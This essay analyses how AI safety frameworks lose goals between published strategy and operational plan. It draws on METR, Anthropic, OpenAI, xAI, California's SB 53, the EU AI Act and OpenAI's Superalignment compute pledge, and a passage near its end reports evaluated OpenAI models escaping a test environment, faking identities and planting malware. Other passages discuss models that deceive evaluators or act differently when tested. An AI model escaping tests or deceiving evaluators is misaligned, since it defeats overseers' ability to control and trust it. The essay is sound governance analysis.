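# How AI safety commitments lose goals between stated strategy and operational plan

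## How a safety aim is supposed to become a working plan

An AI safety commitment is an organisation's published statement that it will take or avoid a stated action to limit the harm its AI systems could cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models have published such commitments since 2023, and California and the European Union now have laws relevant to them. A commitment takes effect only when someone turns it into work, with a test to run, a person responsible for it, a budget and a deadline. The operational plan is the document or set of tasks that settles those details. A goal loss occurs when the plan commits the organisation to less than its strategy did and nobody has accounted for the difference.

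### From aim to evidence

A strategy starts from an aim, the outcome its writers want, such as a low risk of catastrophe. An organisation can't schedule an outcome, so it has to work down from the aim to a commitment, a trigger that determines when the commitment applies, safeguards (measures that reduce the risk from a model), tasks, and finally evidence that somebody has completed them. The table follows one commitment made by Larkfield, an invented company whose next model may contain enough biological knowledge to be dangerous.

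| Link | What it settles | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The outcome wanted | A low risk that a Larkfield model contributes to mass deaths |
| Commitment | What the company will or will not do | No release of a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, until safeguards block that help and protect the model from theft |
| Trigger | When the duty begins | In a controlled trial on a harmless stand-in task, novices with the model succeed at twice the rate of novices with only web search |
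| Safeguard | What reduces the risk | A filter on dangerous requests that outside testers fail to defeat in 300 hours, and secure storage for the model's weights |
| Task | Who, by when, with what | The head of misuse prevention delivers the filter by 1 March with six engineers and $4 million; the head of security delivers the storage by the same date with $9 million |
| Evidence | How others can tell | Signed reports from outside testers on both safeguards, which the release committee reads before it votes on a 1 April launch |

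Larkfield needs two safeguards because anyone who copies the model's weights can run the model without the filter. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, paired the same two protections in a bioweapons example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

Each step down the table required a decision that the line above did not specify. "Substantial help" became a doubled success rate, though Larkfield could have chosen a 50% increase or a fivefold one. Someone also had to choose 300 hours as the length of attack the filter must survive. These choices are not losses, since engineers can't build to a commitment without them, but each rests on an assumption. A filter that survives 300 hours of attack may fail against a group that attacks it for 3,000, and Larkfield would then have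 completed its plan but missed its aim.

### Five kinds of goal loss

Suppose Larkfield's managers now write the plan and part of the commitment goes missing. The simplest case is *omission*, where the plan has a task for the filter but none for storing the weights. Every line of such a plan can be accurate, so a reader can find the gap only by comparing the plan with the commitment.

In *narrowing*, the plan keeps the duty but applies it to fewer cases. Larkfield's planners might take "release" to mean release to the general public, and forty business customers would then get the unfiltered model months earlier.

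*Substitution* replaces what was promised with something easier. The promise might be a filter that outside testers fail to defeat, while the plan requires only 300 hours of outside testing. That task would count as complete even if the testers broke the filter on their first afternoon. Anthropic made this distinction in 2023, when it committed not to deploy certain models if expert attackers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming" (testing a model by attacking it).

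*Added conditions* keep the duty's original wording but attach an exception to it. For example, Larkfield will hold the model back unless a competitor has already released one as capable. *Postponement* moves the date, and its effect depends on the other dates in the plan. If the filter is delayed from 1 March to 1 June and the launch is delayed with it, Larkfield loses only time. If the launch stays on 1 April, customers use the model for two months without the filter, which was the condition of its release.

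The boundaries between the kinds are not always clear. For example, a filter that Larkfield postpones without setting a new date is hard to tell from one it has omitted.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

Companies set out the upper part of this chain in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks from their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and sorts their contents into nine elements.

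The central tool for turning a safety aim into a working plan is the capability threshold, a defined level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

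Coverage of the other elements is uneven. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven cover elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities so that testers do not underestimate it.

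None of METR's nine elements is a budget, a headcount or a delivery date for a safeguard. A framework of this kind therefore reaches about as far as the fourth line of Larkfield's table, and a company can publish a good one while outsiders know nothing about the tasks below that line. The upper lines have gaps too. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks were fuller than before but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, covers more of the chain. The outline in a later version from METR (2025) has separate headings for resources, record keeping, the events that prompt a reassessment, and a changelog.

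### Where the form came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", where "scaling" means the growth of AI systems' abilities. Anthropic adopted the first one on 19 September and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. ARC Evals published its own account a week later.

In that account, METR asked a developer to answer five questions. Which observed AI abilities would make it unsafe to continue? Which protections are necessary to contain the risk? How will the developer test for warning signs early enough to act on them? Will it pause if the protections are not enough for the AI's abilities? How can others verify that it does all this and does not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way? METR wanted companies to move from broad expressions of caution to specific commitments. It expected voluntary commitments to be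 insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, with stricter requirements at each level. Anthropic said perhaps the most notable feature of its *Responsible Capability Scaling* was a commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. At the start, Anthropic had not yet written its measures for level 4, and it committed to writing them before it reached level 3. Changes to the policy needed board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governance bodies.

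The practice became international in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs, and they track the chain closely:

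- Paragraphs I to III ask signatories to assess risks across a model's life, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they will keep risks within them. Outsiders or the company should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.
- Paragraph IV covers what happens at the threshold. In the extreme case, a company that cannot bring the risk down undertakes not to develop or deploy the model at all.
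- Paragraph V asks for continued investment in all of this, and paragraph VI for named roles and responsibilities with "sufficient resources".
- Paragraphs VII and VIII deal with openness. Companies report publicly on implementation, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

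Signatories also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, which is the only deadline in the text. Twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had one by December 2025. The text sets no penalty, and each company decides for itself what resources are sufficient.

### What the law adds

California was the first US state to legislate specifically for advanced AI (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Its law, SB 53, was due to take effect in January 2026. The enacted text (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more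 than $1 billion of damage. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The law lists ten topics a framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations and internal governance, and lets the developer decide how to address them. Larkfield could set its trigger at a doubled success rate or a tenfold one. Either would satisfy the duty to describe a threshold, and Larkfield would have to keep to whichever it chose.

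SB 53 also lost content before it was enacted. A California State Assembly committee analysis records late amendments that narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exemption, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators made these changes in public, whereas outsiders can't count on seeing the changes a company's managers make to an internal plan. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may now go further. In November 2026 it published recommendations that the state set the baseline standards instead of the companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting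 even stronger* (2026).

The EU's AI Act bases a company's duties on risk rather than on the company's own text. It adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists four: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

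Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories write, implement and update a framework, use stated criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable enough to proceed, and report to the Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The code also covers the task line of the chain by requiring signatories to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people who hold these responsibilities must get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. If Larkfield signed the code and named a head of security but gave that person no budget, it would fail to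 meet this requirement even if its framework were flawless.

### Telling a revision from a loss

Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. Companies have good reasons to revise, such as outdated tests and better safeguards, so a difference between two texts does not by itself show that a goal has been lost. It helps to ask whether the organisation announced the change, whether it gave a reason, and whether another measure now serves the aim.

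Larkfield might find that its four-month trial with novices is too slow for a model it updates every few weeks. It could then replace the trial with a panel of biologists who score the model's answers, lower the threshold to allow for the panel's errors, and publish the change with this explanation. That would be a legitimate revision, even if a critic thought the panel was a worse measure. If Larkfield put the same panel in its plan without announcing the change, the revision might be just as sound, but outsiders couldn't tell, so an auditor should record a loss until Larkfield explains it.

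A harder case is a company that openly drops a measure without replacing it. Larkfield announces that it is cancelling secure storage because it costs too much. The public knows the reason, but no measure protects the weights, so the plan still falls short of the strategy. If Larkfield also publicly withdrew the aim, the documents would agree. The dispute would then be over whether the new policy is acceptable, which cannot be settled by comparing the documents.

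Existing rules cover the test only in part. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish changes to their approach and the reasons for them, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a material modification and its justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require the developer to replace a measure it drops. The Seoul text comes closer to requiring this, since under it companies are meant to add mitigations as needed to keep risks below their thresholds, but the companies set the thresholds themselves.

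It also matters when a company writes an exception. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to keep scaling if it believed competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk, but only after it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself. A company that adopts this clause at the outset and later invokes it on those terms is following its policy. But if a company inserts an exemption for competition without these requirements shortly before its model reaches a threshold, it has added a condition, and publishing a reason would not make up for the missing protection.

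## Goals lost between many approvals and owners

A plan can fall short of its strategy even when everyone involved supports the aim. The work may need money from one office, staff from another and a signature from a third, and each office has other work to do. Political scientists study this stage as policy implementation, and their best-known case is a jobs programme in Oakland, California.

### The Oakland jobs programme

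In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency for depressed areas, announced about $23 million of public works in Oakland. It expected them to create about 3,000 jobs, mostly for unemployed black residents. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the agency planned to build a hangar and a terminal and lease space to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost none of the plan had been carried out.

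In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky traced the delay to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials needed a long series of approvals and then had to keep each agreement in force. Even supporters of the programme could hold it up because they preferred another project, felt no urgency, or lacked the power to deliver what they had agreed to.

The number of participants grew with the number of objectives. According to *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977), the EDA wanted projects that were financially sound, stimulated growth and employed many of Oakland's jobless black residents. Few of those residents had the skills the projects required, so the programme also needed training, which brought in the Department of Labor. The EDA created a special task force to speed up the work, but its other staff in Washington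 apparently did not share the task force's urgency.

The programme's final results are in dispute. Pressman and Wildavsky judged it a failure, apart from one small health centre. Miernyk reports that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 Oakland projects by the end of 1972. The city's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the *New York Times* that the terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the regular employment figures covered five counties. If the mayor was right, minority workers got roughly 2,000 jobs, but nobody knows how many of those workers had been unemployed. Oakland is good evidence that ordinary approvals can delay a programme for years, but weaker evidence that they ultimately make it fail.

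### The arithmetic of seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points at which the programme needed a decision, which together required 70 separate agreements. They then asked how likely all 70 were to succeed. If each of *n* agreements succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*n*.

| Chance that each agreement succeeds | Chance that all 70 succeed | Number of agreements that brings the overall chance below one half |
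|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 4 |

A manager who needs 70 offices to agree will fail about 97 times in 100, even if each office is 95% likely to agree. The manager will probably feel confident on hearing the 95% figure.

However, the formula predicts too much failure. Governments do finish programmes that need dozens of approvals, which would almost never happen if the formula were right. It assumes that a single refusal ends the programme and that each decision is independent of the rest. In 1982, the political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed to tactics that break these assumptions. Officials can ask again after a refusal, put several approvals into one package, or win over a few participants early so that others join a project that already looks likely to succeed. They can also shrink the programme so that it needs fewer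 approvals.

The next table applies each tactic to the 95% case, with invented figures for the size of the effect.

| Tactic | Calculation | Chance of complete success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95^70 | 0.03 |
| A second attempt after any refusal | (1 − 0.05²)^70 | 0.84 |
| Ten packages of seven agreements | 0.95^10 | 0.60 |
| Ten early agreements that raise the other sixty to 99.5% | 0.95^10 × 0.995^60 | 0.44 |
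| Half the programme, with 35 agreements | 0.95^35 | 0.17 |

Allowing a second attempt at each agreement makes the largest difference here. An agreement then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 400 cases (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Even if each attempt has only an 80% chance of succeeding, four attempts per agreement give the whole programme about an 89% chance.

These gains come with delays. If a programme needs 70 agreements and each has a 95% chance of being given, officials should expect three or four refusals on the first attempt. If each refusal adds three months and the approvals come one after another, the programme finishes about ten months late. That delay could be harmless for a port terminal, but Larkfield, the invented AI company, needs its filter before its model launches and gains little from one that arrives ten months after the launch.

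Asking again also helps only if the answer can change. A finance director who refuses because the company wants the money for products will probably refuse next month for the same reason. The calculation for second attempts treats the two answers as independent, just as Pressman and Wildavsky's formula treats the 70 agreements as independent.

An official who drops half of a programme's projects to save the rest makes success more likely by giving up part of the goal. If the strategy still promises the whole goal, that part has been lost, and the official may report the cut as good management.

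### Participants who agree and then change the goal

In this arithmetic, every answer is a yes or a no. In *The Implementation Game* (1977), the public policy scholar Eugene Bardach described the manoeuvres, which he called games, that participants use after they have said yes. In "piling on", people attach their own objectives to a programme that is gaining support, until it has more to do than it can manage. In "keeping the peace", officials soften a goal because pursuing it fully would start a fight. In "tenacity", one participant holds out for favourable terms even though this stalls the whole programme.

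Suppose Larkfield's head of misuse prevention asks the product team for help with the filter on dangerous biology requests. The product team agrees, provided the filter also catches spam and copyright violations, because customers complain about those. The budget stays at six engineers and $4 million. Perhaps half the engineers' time now goes to spam and copyright violations, which have no connection with mass deaths. Someone who checked only for approvals would miss this, because every manager has approved the filter.

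Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that frontline workers such as police officers, teachers and social workers help to make policy, because they decide how it applies to each person they deal with. They have too little time and money for the demands on them, so they develop routines and shortcuts, which become the policy that citizens experience.

AI companies also have front-line staff. A tester at Larkfield with two weeks to examine five models must choose which attacks to try and decide when an ambiguous answer counts as dangerous. The comparison with Lipsky's cases is loose, since a tester examines software and a social worker deals with people who often cannot go elsewhere. But in both jobs, someone short of time makes the decisive judgement about how to apply a rule set by superiors. Two testers could therefore follow the same plan, and only one might find the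 flaw that should stop the launch.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into the problem over four years, a commitment that should have been easier to track than most. Compute is processing power, which AI researchers need for experiments and which a company's product teams also want.

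The pledge had a number, a baseline, a period and two named leaders, but no delivery schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for the 20%. The source offered three readings. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team might get 20,000 chips in each of the four years, 5,000 in each year, or 1,000 a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team with 1,000 chips in its first year would be 19,000 short on the first reading but on schedule on the third.

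Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them confirmed that it never received close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget rounds, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

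Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, for a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, that it received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. The blogger thezvi quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of that compute was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

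The two reports agree, though some of the same people may have spoken to both. Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike went on the record after resigning in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The *New Yorker*'s figure is a share of all the company's compute, while the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had since doubled, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, still below the 5% a year that spreading the pledge evenly would have provided.

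When US senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the compute to be for safety work across the company, and that it was keeping its promise. Its 2023 announcement partly supports this answer, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But in the same announcement, OpenAI pledged the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20%, it has replaced its promise with an easier one.

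It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the four-year period runs from July 2023 to July 2027 and the wording would let the company deliver most of the compute near the end. The reporting does make it likely that OpenAI never turned the pledge into an operational plan. A plan would have stated how much compute the team would get each quarter, so a refusal would have visibly departed from it.

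The quarterly budget mattered because it multiplied the number of approvals the team needed, a problem Pressman and Wildavsky would have recognised. An allocation fixed at the start needs one approval, while a four-year allocation that managers review every quarter needs sixteen. If the team had a 90% chance of approval in each review, independently of the others, its chance of passing all sixteen would be less than one in five (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19).

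OpenAI's case differs from Oakland's because the EDA had to satisfy many offices, most of which had little interest in Oakland, while Superalignment depended on a few executives who wanted the same chips for something else. One refusal therefore made the next more likely, and persistence was of little use. The team also lost its strongest advocate after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Sources told Kahn that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five sources said access worsened after these events, while one said the team had struggled from the start.

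### Safety teams that closed or moved

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company closed the Superalignment team within a year of announcing it, leaving about 25 people to be reassigned. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism with a different approach to safety, which put more weight on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about how to control far more powerful ones. That is a defensible research judgement, but testing current models does not do the job the company had given Superalignment.

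In September 2024, OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. A month later, it broke up its AGI Readiness team. By February 2026, it had disbanded the Mission Alignment team too. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

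All seven people on the team still have jobs at OpenAI, but their duties don't automatically follow them to their new teams. Their new managers have separate targets and may have no reason to keep the old work going. If OpenAI listed the team's responsibilities and named a new owner for each, outsiders could tell whether the work had continued.

The largest change came in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

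Later that month, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have sought comment before publishing, and noted the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

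Both sides describe separate leaders for separate kinds of risk, but they disagree about whether those leaders still make up a team. The arrangement was not entirely new. When an earlier head of Preparedness changed jobs in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams already shared the work and that a committee called the Safety Advisory Group had taken over its governance. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Scandinaro held the post for about five months before moving to work on AI that improves itself.

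These changes make it harder to find out who is responsible for a particular safeguard, though they do not prove that OpenAI dropped any. People inside the company may have the same difficulty. One former employee told a journalist in 2025 that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

### One safety team or many

There is a good argument for spreading safety work across a company. The Next Web points out that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Members of a central team assess models that other people build, whereas a biologist who sits with the engineers may notice a problem earlier and can help fix it the same week.

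Spreading the work across teams can also reduce the number of approvals needed. If a central team needs ten product teams to cooperate, and each is 95% likely to do so, all ten will cooperate only about 60% of the time. A specialist inside each product team has fewer people to persuade.

OpenAI's conduct gives this view some support. In early August 2026, after the reported break-up, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Somebody there evidently still had the power to slow development. But the company has not said who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from the new structure or relied on work the Preparedness team had already done.

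The main argument for a separate team is that it avoids conflicting duties. A manager who must launch a product by Friday has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and a specialist who reports to that manager has a reason not to object. A separate team can also look across different kinds of risk. The Next Web reports that OpenAI models under evaluation escaped a test environment, coordinated with each other, faked identities and planted malware on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A cybersecurity lead might see that as an attack on a website, while a lead for self-improvement might see models acting outside human control, so someone has to be responsible for both risks.

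The Superalignment team complicates that case, because it was separate. A co-founder led it and it had a public promise of resources, but it still could not get the chips it asked for. Separation gives a team little protection if other executives control its budget. A team that can hold back a release, or that has an allocation nobody can cut without the board's agreement, is in a much stronger position whether or not it is separate.

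A company can combine the two structures by placing specialists with the engineers and making one person, who has no product to launch, responsible for each published commitment. That person needs a budget and the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's statement of 18 August partly meets this standard by naming Jain as the head to whom the risk leaders report. Under the July reorganisation, however, the safety teams answer to an executive who is also responsible for research, so the same person may have to speak for both a safety test and a research project when they compete for the same chips.

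## Measures that take the place of the aim

A safety plan can have an owner, a budget and all the necessary approvals but still miss its aim. Managers want to know whether the work is succeeding, but they can't directly observe whether people would keep control of a powerful AI system, so they measure something easier. Goal displacement occurs when an organisation starts to pursue the measure, or some other means to its aim, as an end in itself. In a plan, this usually appears as substitution, where a measure takes the place of the aim.

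### How a means becomes an end

The sociologist Robert Michels described an early case in *Political Parties* (1911), which dealt mainly with Germany's Social Democrats. The party had built an organisation to bring about socialism. By the time Michels wrote, it had paid officials, newspapers and large funds, which it could lose in a confrontation with the state. Its leaders became cautious, and preserving the organisation became their purpose.

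Robert Merton found the same process among ordinary officials in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Organisations train officials to follow rules because the rules usually serve a purpose, and some officials then apply a rule even where it defeats that purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. When Balchen sought US citizenship, officials ruled that he had failed to meet the requirement of five years' continuous residence because he had gone to Antarctica with an American expedition.

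W. Keith Warner and A. Eugene Havens argued in 1968 that intangible goals are the easiest to displace. A charity that aims to improve rural life will struggle to show whether it has done so, but it can count its members, meetings and donations. Staff gradually shift their attention to what they can count, and nobody can prove that the original goal has suffered. Preventing an AI catastrophe is just as hard to measure, since a year without one may mean that the safeguards worked or that nothing tested them.

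In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr blamed rewards. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people mainly for research, so a lecturer who neglects students to write papers is acting sensibly. Kerr thought one cause was managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads them to reward whatever they can count.

### School tests and hospital waits

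In the 1990s Texas rated its schools partly on the share of pupils who passed a state test, and schools could exempt some pupils with disabilities or limited English from it. Suppose 700 of a district's 1,000 pupils would pass. If the district exempts 100 who would fail, its pass rate rises from 70% to 78% without any pupil learning more.

Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, examined how far Texas districts used exemptions in this way. They treated a high exemption rate as a form of cheating, and found it more common in districts with scarce resources and extreme demands. That fits Kerr's account, since the districts least able to raise scores by teaching had the most to gain from exemptions. However, some exemptions are legitimate, so a high rate does not prove that a district cheated. Another Texas analysis, reported in Education Week (2000), concluded that more research was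 needed to tell whether exemptions had raised schools' ratings.

Later work has come closer to showing cause. Choi used records of Texas pupils from 1994 to 2019 to study what happened when the state began to count special education pupils in school ratings. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. Schools responded by exempting more of these pupils, especially those with low past scores, which narrowed the measure again. The exclusion led to fewer high school graduations and less employment in adulthood.

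Other tests also cast doubt on the state's reported gains. Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, reported that the share of students who passed all three of the state's exit tests rose 20% between 1994 and 1997. Over the same period, the share who passed a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. Different groups of students sat the two tests, so the comparison is rough. *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) describes a similar pattern within one large urban district, where gains on the state test did not appear on a second test that carried no penalties.

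English hospitals provide evidence on both sides. From 2001 the government gave National Health Service organisations star ratings based largely on targets, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared the reported results with evidence from auditors, inspectors and surveys about how hospitals and ambulance services had achieved them.

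The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only about 40% before the target counted towards their star rating, but a year later even the worst reached nearly 70%.

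Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had altered their records so that late responses appeared to fall within eight minutes. The worst harm came from neglecting work that had no target. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

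Even so, the targets probably did shorten waits. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which had no such penalties, and found that English waiting times for planned treatment fell without apparent harm to other care. A shorter wait is good for a patient, so even a hospital manager who cared only about the number had to help people to reach it honestly. AI companies seldom have a measure that they can meet honestly only by helping people.

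### From loss of control to a pass mark

xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted an unusually clear numerical limit. METR noted that it relied on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most other companies with safety frameworks. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), in which it planned an update within three months. The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed in August. In it, the company's criterion for accepting the risk of losing control of a model was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK.

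The table shows how xAI got from the aim to that number. The wording of the aim follows xAI's later definition of loss of control.

| Step | xAI's version | What the step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People can reliably direct, modify and shut down the model | Nothing yet |
| Threshold | The model's tendency to deceive is low enough for deployment | A model that seeks power or resists shutdown without lying |
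| Proxy test | MASK, a set of questions that put a model under pressure to lie | Lies the model tells for purposes of its own, and facts it withholds |
| Pass mark | The model lies on fewer than half of the questions | Any requirement to tell the truth on the rest |

xAI had reasons for these choices. It considered exact scenarios for losing control speculative and hard to specify, whereas engineers can measure a tendency to deceive. It tracked hacking ability separately, as a misuse risk, and it tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but set no limit on it. It also acknowledged that realistic tests are difficult to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises one. The company said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. Four months later, it repeated the same plan and the same single limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence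 Framework* (2025), written to comply with California's SB 53.

### What the honesty test measures

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and tells you so, is inaccurate but honest. The test therefore compares what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe, in three steps:

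1. The tester gives the model a situation with a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions check that the model's belief is consistent.
2. Another AI model reads the answers and records what each one implies about the fact.
3. A program compares the statement with the belief, and a mismatch counts as a lie.

The test has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of examples, including requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the tester tells the model that it is a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes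 in that role but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

The critic considered MASK nearly irrelevant to catastrophic loss of control. In the zoo example, the model lies because its instructions push it to. The more dangerous model would have its own goals and behave honestly during tests to gain people's trust, so it could score 0% on MASK.

Ren and colleagues have evidence that their benchmark, MASK, detects lying. They removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This result supports MASK as a test of whether a model will lie when someone wants it to, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers. It does not show that a model with a low score would let people shut it down.

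### What the limit allowed

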